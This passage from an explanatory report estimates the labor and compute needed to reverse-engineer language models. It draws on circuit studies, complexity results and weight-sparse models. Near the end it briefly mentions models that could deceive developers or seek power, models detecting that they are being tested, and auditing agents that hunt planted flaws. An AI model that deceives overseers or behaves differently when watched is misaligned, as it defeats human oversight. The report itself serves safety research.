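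|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Can't do the task | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that all three models know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the rows rises steadily with model size in Pythia, and the two families differ far more from each other than large models do from small ones. Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than parameter count does. But the two families had different training data and methods, so the experiment can't show that shared keys and values are the cause of the difference. The paper also gives two counts of the factual recall heads in the smallest Qwen model, eight in one place and one in another.

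A low count doesn't necessarily make the behaviour easier to explain. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI and facts is in the first layer, so removing it may stop the behaviour by disrupting everything that follows. That wouldn't explain how the model produces the behaviour. Venkatesh's control for IOI doesn't rule this out, because it removed a random head from the middle of the model.

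### IOI without attention heads

A different architecture is a harder test of whether earlier work saves labor. Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters and no attention heads. Mamba instead carries information forward in a hidden state that it updates at each token. Each layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens.

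The researchers could reuse the task, the patching methods and the automated search tools. They patched the layers one at a time and found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. Its convolution moves information about each name one token forward. At the end of the prompt, the layer then writes the information that the answer depends on. To test how the layer represents names, they subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. This changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time.

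Compute was not a serious obstacle, because all the experiments ran on one type of workstation graphics card. The methods carried over to the new architecture, but knowing the 26 heads of GPT-2 small did not tell the researchers what layer 39 would do, so they had to work out much of the explanation again. Their explanation is only partial, and the open questions they list include what the earlier layers do and how later layers decode the answer.

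### Another behaviour in GPT-2 small

To isolate the effect of complexity, we should compare different behaviours in the same model. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small, the model Wang's team had used for IOI, performs the greater-than task of choosing an end year later than the start year.

The team used path patching with prompts whose start year ended in 01, which should make almost any end year acceptable. They found a circuit of seven heads and four MLP layers. The heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers raise the scores of larger numbers. When the rest of the model received the 01 prompts, the circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance.

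Hanna and colleagues write that they can't give a conclusive answer to how the MLP layers make the greater-than comparison. Within one layer, no single neuron computes greater-than, but the ten most important neurons together roughly do. The layers' inputs arrange the years in order, which looked like a promising mechanism, but removing the dimensions that carry that order hardly changed performance.

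Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu began the project in a Redwood research programme, and Alexandre Variengien supervised it. If they started around the beginning of 2023, about four months passed before the paper appeared in May:

low estimate: 4 months × 2 people × 25% of their time + 1 supervisor × 0.25 months ≈ 2 person-months

high estimate: 4 months × 2 people × 75% of their time + 1 supervisor × 1 month = 7 person-months

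The starting date and shares of time are assumptions. The estimated range is lower than the 5 to 17 person-months for IOI, as expected for a simpler behaviour. But Wang's team also had to develop path patching, which Hanna and colleagues could reuse, so some of the difference is due to better tools.

### Measures of complexity

Complexity could mean the number of components in a circuit, the number of steps in its algorithm, or the range of inputs the explanation has to cover. The table lists all three for the five circuit analyses that have a labor bracket. The step counts are approximate and depend on how finely one divides the algorithm.

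| Behaviour | Components | Steps | Inputs studied | Labor (person-months, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 7 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | One sentence pattern | 2 to 7 |
| Modular addition | 4 heads, 512 neurons | 3 | All possible inputs | 3.5 to 12 |
| Multiple choice | 32 heads, 13 MLP layers | 3 | Six exam topics | 4 to 17 |
| IOI | 26 heads | 3 | 15 sentence patterns | 5 to 17 |
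| Curve detection | 10 neurons and their inputs | 5 | Photographs and drawings | 6 to 36 |

The number of components in a circuit is a poor predictor of how much work it takes to analyze. Modular addition has the most components, yet its bracket is among the lowest because most of the neurons do the same job. Components also differ greatly in size. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons but counts as one component in the greater-than circuit.

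Even with the same units, the count can be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying an earlier token. Circuits found with rare tokens were systematically larger than those found with common ones. But in every model above 70 million parameters, connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance, so the additional connections did not make the algorithm more complex to explain.

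The number of steps predicts labor best in these five cases. Greater-than has the fewest steps and the lowest labor range, and curve detection has the most steps and the highest range. Each new step needs its own hypothesis and test, while a single hypothesis and test may cover ten copies of the same step. The evidence is weak, since the ranges overlap and the curve team's stricter standard could explain why its range is the highest. Planners also can't count the steps in advance, because the purpose of the work is to find them.

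The range of inputs is known from the start, and widening it can increase the number of steps and components. Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit on three related prompts. It kept 98.8% and 88.9% of performance on two, but only 67.8% on the third, a list of increasing years. Adding another MLP layer and two heads raised that to 90.3%. Similarly, the explanation of Chinchilla's heads partly failed on random letters. A labor estimate for "understanding greater-than" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which prompts it covers.

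### What makes the next circuit cheaper

Explaining one circuit makes the next easier to explain only if the two share components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model reuses the IOI circuit for another task. They first found the same types of heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the original model. They then studied how it answers questions that describe three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one.

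Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads use this to decide what to copy. The main difference is that the model uses the repetition to rule out a name in IOI and to find the right object in the colour task. Finding the object relies on three heads that the model does not use for IOI.

A researcher who already understood the IOI circuit would therefore have only three new heads to interpret out of 28, or 11%. If every new behaviour overlapped this much, interpreting the heads for ten behaviours would take about twice as much work as for one:

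1 + 9 × 3/28 ≈ 2

The calculation leaves out the work of finding each circuit, which Merullo and colleagues still had to do for the colour task. It is also based on an unusually favourable pair of tasks, which they chose after suspecting that both required similar processes. They note that the greater-than task shares essentially no heads or behaviours with IOI in GPT-2 small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this and later research, and advises against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

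When a model reuses a circuit, the labor spent analysing it can also help explain errors on other tasks. When Hanna and colleagues asked GPT-2 small for the start year of an event that ended in a given year, it used the greater-than circuit and wrongly predicted later years. Merullo and colleagues made four heads behave during the colour task as they do in IOI, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

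Symmetry reduces labor in a similar way, as it did for the curve detectors, but language models have no obvious equivalent of rotating an image. Better tools make components faster to find. Neither helps much when a component's role is unlike anything researchers have seen.

### What makes it more expensive

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why models above 70 billion parameters may be harder to analyze. There are more ways for components in different layers to combine, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend more diffusely on many heads. The growth in combinations is easy to calculate, but the claim about superposition is a hypothesis.

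With 78 heads in each of its 100 layers, the reference model has about 30 million pairs of heads in different layers. Counting queries, keys and values separately gives 90 million connections, compared with 28,512 in GPT-2 small. Testing them all for one behaviour, with the same four passes on 200 pairs of 20-token prompts, would take:

(9 × 10⁷) × 200 × 4 × 20 × (2.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 5% of the compute used to train the model, or roughly 3 million times what the same search takes on GPT-2 small. Gradient-based methods avoid most of this compute, but the requirements become large again when researchers use SAE features as components. Yin and colleagues point out that methods for learning which connections to keep need a parameter for each candidate connection, and the number of candidates grows with the square of the dictionary size.

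Backup heads add human work as well as computation, because researchers have to test combinations of heads. The Chinchilla team suspected that backups had distorted some of its results. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that one head in the 160-million-parameter model stopped copying names partway through training, yet the model continued to perform IOI by the same algorithm with other heads. Researchers would therefore have to revise a labelled list of components when training continues.

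Long outputs may add even more work. These circuit analyses of language models each explain the choice of a single token, but an answer or a chain of reasoning can contain thousands. If a researcher needed three hours to read the attribution graph for one token, and every graph needed a fresh explanation, a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about 19 person-months. The figure should be lower because many tokens are predictable and many graphs would share features, but nobody has measured how much lower. Explaining each token separately could also miss a plan that extends over the whole answer.

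### Size and complexity considered separately

Compute clearly grows with model size. Each run of a dense model takes compute in proportion to its parameter count, and an exhaustive search multiplies that by the number of connections, which also grows.

The best evidence on labor is the comparison between IOI and Chinchilla. The estimated ranges are consistent with anything from a three-quarters drop in labor to more than a tripling between IOI and Chinchilla. They rule out growth in proportion to model size, which would have required at least 2,800 person-months. Much of the effect of size may instead appear as lower coverage, since the team explained only the end of Chinchilla's circuit, and as engineering work that small models don't require. Within one model family, the labor needed to repeat an analysis should grow slowly with size as long as the algorithm stays the same.

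Complexity probably has a stronger effect on labor, because people have to form and test a hypothesis for each new kind of step. We can't estimate how fast labor grows with complexity from the existing data, because even in the closest comparison, between Greater-than and IOI, the brackets overlap and the later team had better tools.

In practice, the effects of model size and behaviour complexity on cost are hard to separate, because the most complex behaviours appear only in large models and researchers can't study them in a smaller, simpler model first. Multiple-choice answering was already such a case in 2023, even though researchers examined only the step of turning a known answer into a letter. Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that small models could do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

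## What would it cost to reverse-engineer a whole frontier model?

Nobody has reverse-engineered a whole language model of the kind people use, so any cost estimate has to be extrapolated from smaller projects. The estimate also depends on whether researchers try to explain every component, every behaviour on a stated list, or only the mechanisms that matter for safety, such as those behind deception. For the reference model, the labor estimates for these targets range from about four to more than a million person-years.

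A person-year is 12 person-months, or 1,920 hours. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this kind of research. The entry gives no basis for that range, and many of the papers it lists develop methods instead of explaining a model. The comparisons below use 150 people and assume, generously, that all of them would stop their other work.

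### Every component

The reference model has 4 million MLP neurons. The curve detector research took an estimated 0.6 to 3.6 person-months per neuron, and at that rate explaining them all would take:

low estimate: 4,000,000 × 0.6 = 2.4 million person-months = 200,000 person-years

high estimate: 4,000,000 × 3.6 = 14.4 million person-months = 1.2 million person-years

The whole field would need between 1,300 and 8,000 years. Other rates from past work give very different totals:

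| Unit and rate | Time per unit | Units | Person-years | Years for 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, curve detectors | 96 to 576 hours | 4 million | 200,000 to 1.2 million | 1,300 to 8,000 |
| Neurons, InceptionV1 as a whole | 40 minutes to 6.4 hours | 4 million | 1,400 to 13,000 | 9 to 89 |
| Neurons, modular addition | 1 to 4 hours | 4 million | 2,100 to 8,300 | 14 to 56 |
| Features in one layer, reading only | 1 minute | 1 billion | 8,700 | 58 |
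| Features in all 100 layers, reading only | 1 minute | 100 billion | 870,000 | 5,800 |

The architecture determines the number of neurons, so almost all the uncertainty in the total labor needed to explain them comes from the time each one takes. At the slowest rate, a neuron takes about 860 times as long as at the fastest, mainly because the standard of explanation differs. Both rates may underestimate the time needed for a language model, where a person could spend 40 minutes on a polysemantic neuron and still miss several of its meanings.

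Attention heads would add little to the total. At the 31 to 105 hours per head that the IOI analysis took, 7,800 heads would take 130 to 430 person-years.

Dictionary features should be easier to describe than neurons, but there may be far more of them. A minute per feature is only enough to read some examples and write a label. Even at the lowest curve detector rate, a billion features would take 50 million person-years. The number of features is also a guess, and the earlier range of 12 million to 860 million per layer gives between 100 and 7,500 person-years per layer at a minute each. Training billion-feature dictionaries would also take about 170 times the model's pretraining compute.

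### Every behaviour on a list

A list limits the work to behaviours that someone has written down. If each took as much labor as IOI, an estimated 5 to 17 person-months, the totals would be:

| Behaviours on the list | Person-years | Years for 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 to 140 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 420 to 1,400 | 3 to 9 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 to 14,000 | 28 to 94 |
| 1 million | 420,000 to 1.4 million | 2,800 to 9,400 |

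The length of the list matters far more than the uncertainty about IOI, and nobody knows how long a complete list would be. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) used 20 Python tasks, including choosing the right quotation mark to close a string and deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. At that level of detail, a thousand items wouldn't cover Python, let alone everything else a frontier model can do.

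The estimated effort per behaviour is probably too low as well. IOI is simpler than most tasks people give a frontier model, and months of work on it left the MLP layers unexplained. A list of behaviours also can't include those that nobody has noticed yet.

Compute need not be a constraint if researchers estimate the effect of each connection between heads from gradients. On 200 pairs of prompts, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per behaviour, so a thousand behaviours would take less than a millionth of pretraining compute. Testing every connection exactly on the same prompts would take about 5% of pretraining compute per behaviour, or 48 times pretraining compute for a thousand. With the gradient method, most of the time would therefore be spent by people interpreting the results.

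### Only the mechanisms that matter for safety

Because understanding everything a frontier model does is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest studying narrow but important areas such as deception, refusal and goal-seeking. The size of this job depends on how many mechanisms there are and how hard each is to explain:

low estimate: 10 mechanisms × 5 person-months = 50 person-months ≈ 4 person-years

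high estimate: 100 mechanisms × 170 person-months = 17,000 person-months ≈ 1,400 person-years

All of these inputs are assumptions. The low estimate uses the low IOI figure, and the high estimate uses ten times the high IOI figure, because a deceptive answer may span thousands of tokens and depend on what the model infers about its user. At the high estimate, the work would take the field about nine years. It should need only modest compute, since training a dictionary on specialised text can take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

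This is the only target clearly within reach of the field at its present size. However, the estimate assumes that researchers already know which mechanisms to study. If they explain one mechanism for deception, the model could still have another. To rule that out, they would have to examine the rest of the model, which would take much of the work needed to explain every component.

### Reuse, hierarchy and automation

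These sums multiply a past cost by a count, as if researchers learned nothing from one item that helped with the next. If every new behaviour shared as many heads with known ones as the colour task shares with IOI, a thousand behaviours would require only about 108 times the labor of one:

1 + 999 × 3/28 ≈ 108

That would reduce the estimate from 420–1,400 person-years to 45–153. But the colour task is an unusually favourable case. If the behaviours had as little in common as IOI and greater-than, the estimate would hardly fall at all.

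Understanding neurons in groups could reduce the work. In the curve circuit, symmetry reduced the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. The same factor would lower the curve-detector estimate for 4 million neurons to between 4,000 and 24,000 person-years. But language models have no rotated copies of neurons, and we don't know whether their neurons form other groups that a person could understand together. Such groups do exist in small networks, such as the five frequencies in modular addition.

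Automation could save the most. Suppose an AI agent built on a model as large as the reference model processed a million tokens to explain each neuron:

(4 × 10⁶) × 10⁶ × (2.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 13% of pretraining compute. People could then check a random sample to measure the error rate. If they spent as long on each of the 3,460 explanations in the earlier example as the original team spent on a curve detector, checking would take 170 to 1,040 person-years, or one to seven years of work by the whole field. At an hour each, it would take less than two person-years.

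So with good agents, the human labor depends on how thoroughly people want to check the explanations and whether an error rate is enough for their purposes, instead of on the number of neurons. The calculation also assumes that agents can explain a polysemantic neuron as well as the Distill team explained a curve detector, which nobody has demonstrated.

### Connections outnumber features

The totals may also be too low, because explaining each feature separately doesn't explain how the features interact. With a billion features in each layer, there are 10¹⁸ possible connections from one layer to the next. Most would have no noticeable effect, but the rest could still far outnumber the features.

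In Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings, four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, or about ten each, and the circuit uses nine of the 41. In their circuit for counting brackets, six components have 283 connections, or about 47 each. Training removed most of the connections in these models, so ordinary models should have many more. Even at ten connections per feature and a minute per connection, examining the connections in a layer with a billion features would take about 87,000 person-years, ten times as long as labelling the features.

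Circuits built from SAE features can have thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections, according to earlier work cited by Gao and colleagues. Reading 200,000 connections at a minute each would take about 21 person-months, more than the high estimate for the whole IOI project.

The computation needed to search for connections can also grow faster than the model. Yin and colleagues calculate that CircuitLasso's computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined and the square of the width. A model ten times deeper and ten times wider would have 1,000 times as many parameters, but searching every layer would take about 10,000 times as much computation on the same amount of data.

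### What complexity theory rules out

Some circuit searches may have no efficient solution. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a multi-layer perceptron contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the full network on a particular input. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

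The proof turns a known hard problem into a neural network. In a network of friends, a clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and finding out whether there is a clique of size k is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues build a perceptron with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. They set its weights so that it contains a sufficient circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

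neurons exactly when the friends include a clique of size k. For a clique of four, the circuit has 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method that found small circuits in every perceptron would therefore also find cliques quickly.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended the analysis to many other questions, including which neurons to remove or patch to change an answer. Most of these were also hard, even for networks with few layers. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. The researchers think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data can fail on other inputs.

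Some less demanding problems are easy to solve, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the model's output, along with a single neuron whose removal would break it. A program can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. For 4 million neurons, this takes at most 4 million deletions, far fewer than the 2^4,000,000 possible subsets. But the resulting circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC sometimes gives interesting results partly because it is well suited to problems of this kind.

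These worst-case results rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every perceptron, if the standard conjectures are true, but a particular trained network could still be easy to analyze. The 2025 paper acknowledges that trained networks might have helpful structure, although it says the evidence so far suggests they don't. Some of the hard problems can also be translated into a form that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

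The theorems don't tell us how many FLOP or person-years the reference model would take either. Researchers seldom need the smallest possible circuit. Wang's team explained much of IOI with 26 heads without proving that no smaller set would do. The theorems' main consequence for estimates of labor and compute is that we can't count on better search software to solve the problem for every model.

### Moving the cost into training

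Adolfi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that restricting a network's architecture might make it easier to analyze. Gao, Rajaram and four other OpenAI researchers tried something similar by training transformers to have very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs.

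The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on their 20 tasks. For each task, they used a second training process to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part's activation fixed at its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance, so the models depended on them.

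The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron or an equally small part of an attention head or the residual stream. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the string closes.

The team used the bracket circuit to predict that the full model would fail on long lists. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that findings from a sparse model may sometimes apply to dense ones.

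Gao and colleagues report spending "roughly a researcher-day" on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, a rare first-hand figure. Eight hours is between 1/100 and 1/340 of the estimated labor for IOI. At a day each, 10,000 behaviours would take about 42 person-years. But the team chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and the figure excludes the work of inventing the method and training the models. The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was also less complete.

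The savings in labor come at a high price in compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. For a model as capable as the reference model, training would take:

low estimate: 100 × (7.2 × 10²⁴) = 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

high estimate: 1,000 × (7.2 × 10²⁴) = 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The range happens to include the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP estimated for billion-feature dictionaries at every layer. But the dictionaries only have to be trained once, whereas a sparse model needs extra compute every time someone uses it. Serving a trillion tokens a day with the dense reference model would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A sparse replacement would take at least 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP daily, more than three times the compute used to train the dense model.

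Much of the penalty comes from hardware. Graphics cards are fastest when they multiply large blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way, or using the method to fully explain existing ones, will be infeasible.

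They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, then looking for the same circuits in frontier models. With the same penalty, a sparse model at GPT-3's level would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 4 to 44 times the reference model's training compute. So far, they have found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

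A cheaper option is to train a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, so it isn't known whether a bridge could isolate something like deception in a frontier model.

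A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### Should researchers aim for the whole model?

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is still a sensible goal. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the hopes behind Anthropic's research at the time. The immediate aim was to resolve superposition, and he presented scaling as one of the challenges that would remain afterwards.

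Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved away from that goal. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He expects models to remain too messy for the robust guarantees that some people want. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced his team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

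The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple techniques such as prompting first and adding complexity only if they fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detects that it is being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better there than more complex methods.

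The estimates support this position on guarantees, which would require explaining nearly every component. Partial understanding would take much less labor and compute. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes Nanda's more modest aim as identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time. Suppose a layer has a billion features and the i-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i. The 120 million most common features would then account for 90% of all appearances. Reading only those would take about 1,000 person-years per layer, compared with 8,700 for all of them, and training the dictionaries would take about 2.4 times pretraining compute instead of 170 times. However, a dangerous mechanism may be among the rare features left out.

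Leo Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the goal is still viable because researchers keep finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously. He also thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. The figure of one researcher-day per circuit is good evidence that better methods can cut labor dramatically, but his team's compute figures mean that this saving doesn't yet extend to frontier models. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is also confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, though it has a commercial interest in that view.

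Other objections concern how to choose research when its value is uncertain. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. On this view, an estimate based on today's methods is a poor reason to abandon a line of research, because a breakthrough would make the estimate obsolete. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen downstream measure, but its author admits that it is hard to win support for slow, uncertain work on deep understanding when safety problems are urgent.

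In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target between these positions, which is that interpretability should be able to detect problems in models reliably. According to notes on his essay, *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, if developers don't know why a model behaves as it does, it could deceive them or seek power without any visible sign.

Detecting a model's flaws doesn't require explaining every component, and researchers can test a detection method by planting flaws in models and trying to find them. If the method found all of 59 planted flaws, they could be 95% confident that it would find at least 95% of similar ones. Assuming each flaw takes one person-month, the test would take about five person-years. Published results suggest that methods are still some way from passing. Even when Anthropic combined many runs of its auditing agents in 2025, the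 agents found the planted flaw less than half the time. A method that passed might still miss flaws that arise naturally and look nothing like the planted ones.

The field has not settled on one of these goals since. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current research orientations. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. The person-year estimates above are for a single model, which developers may replace long before anyone finishes explaining it.
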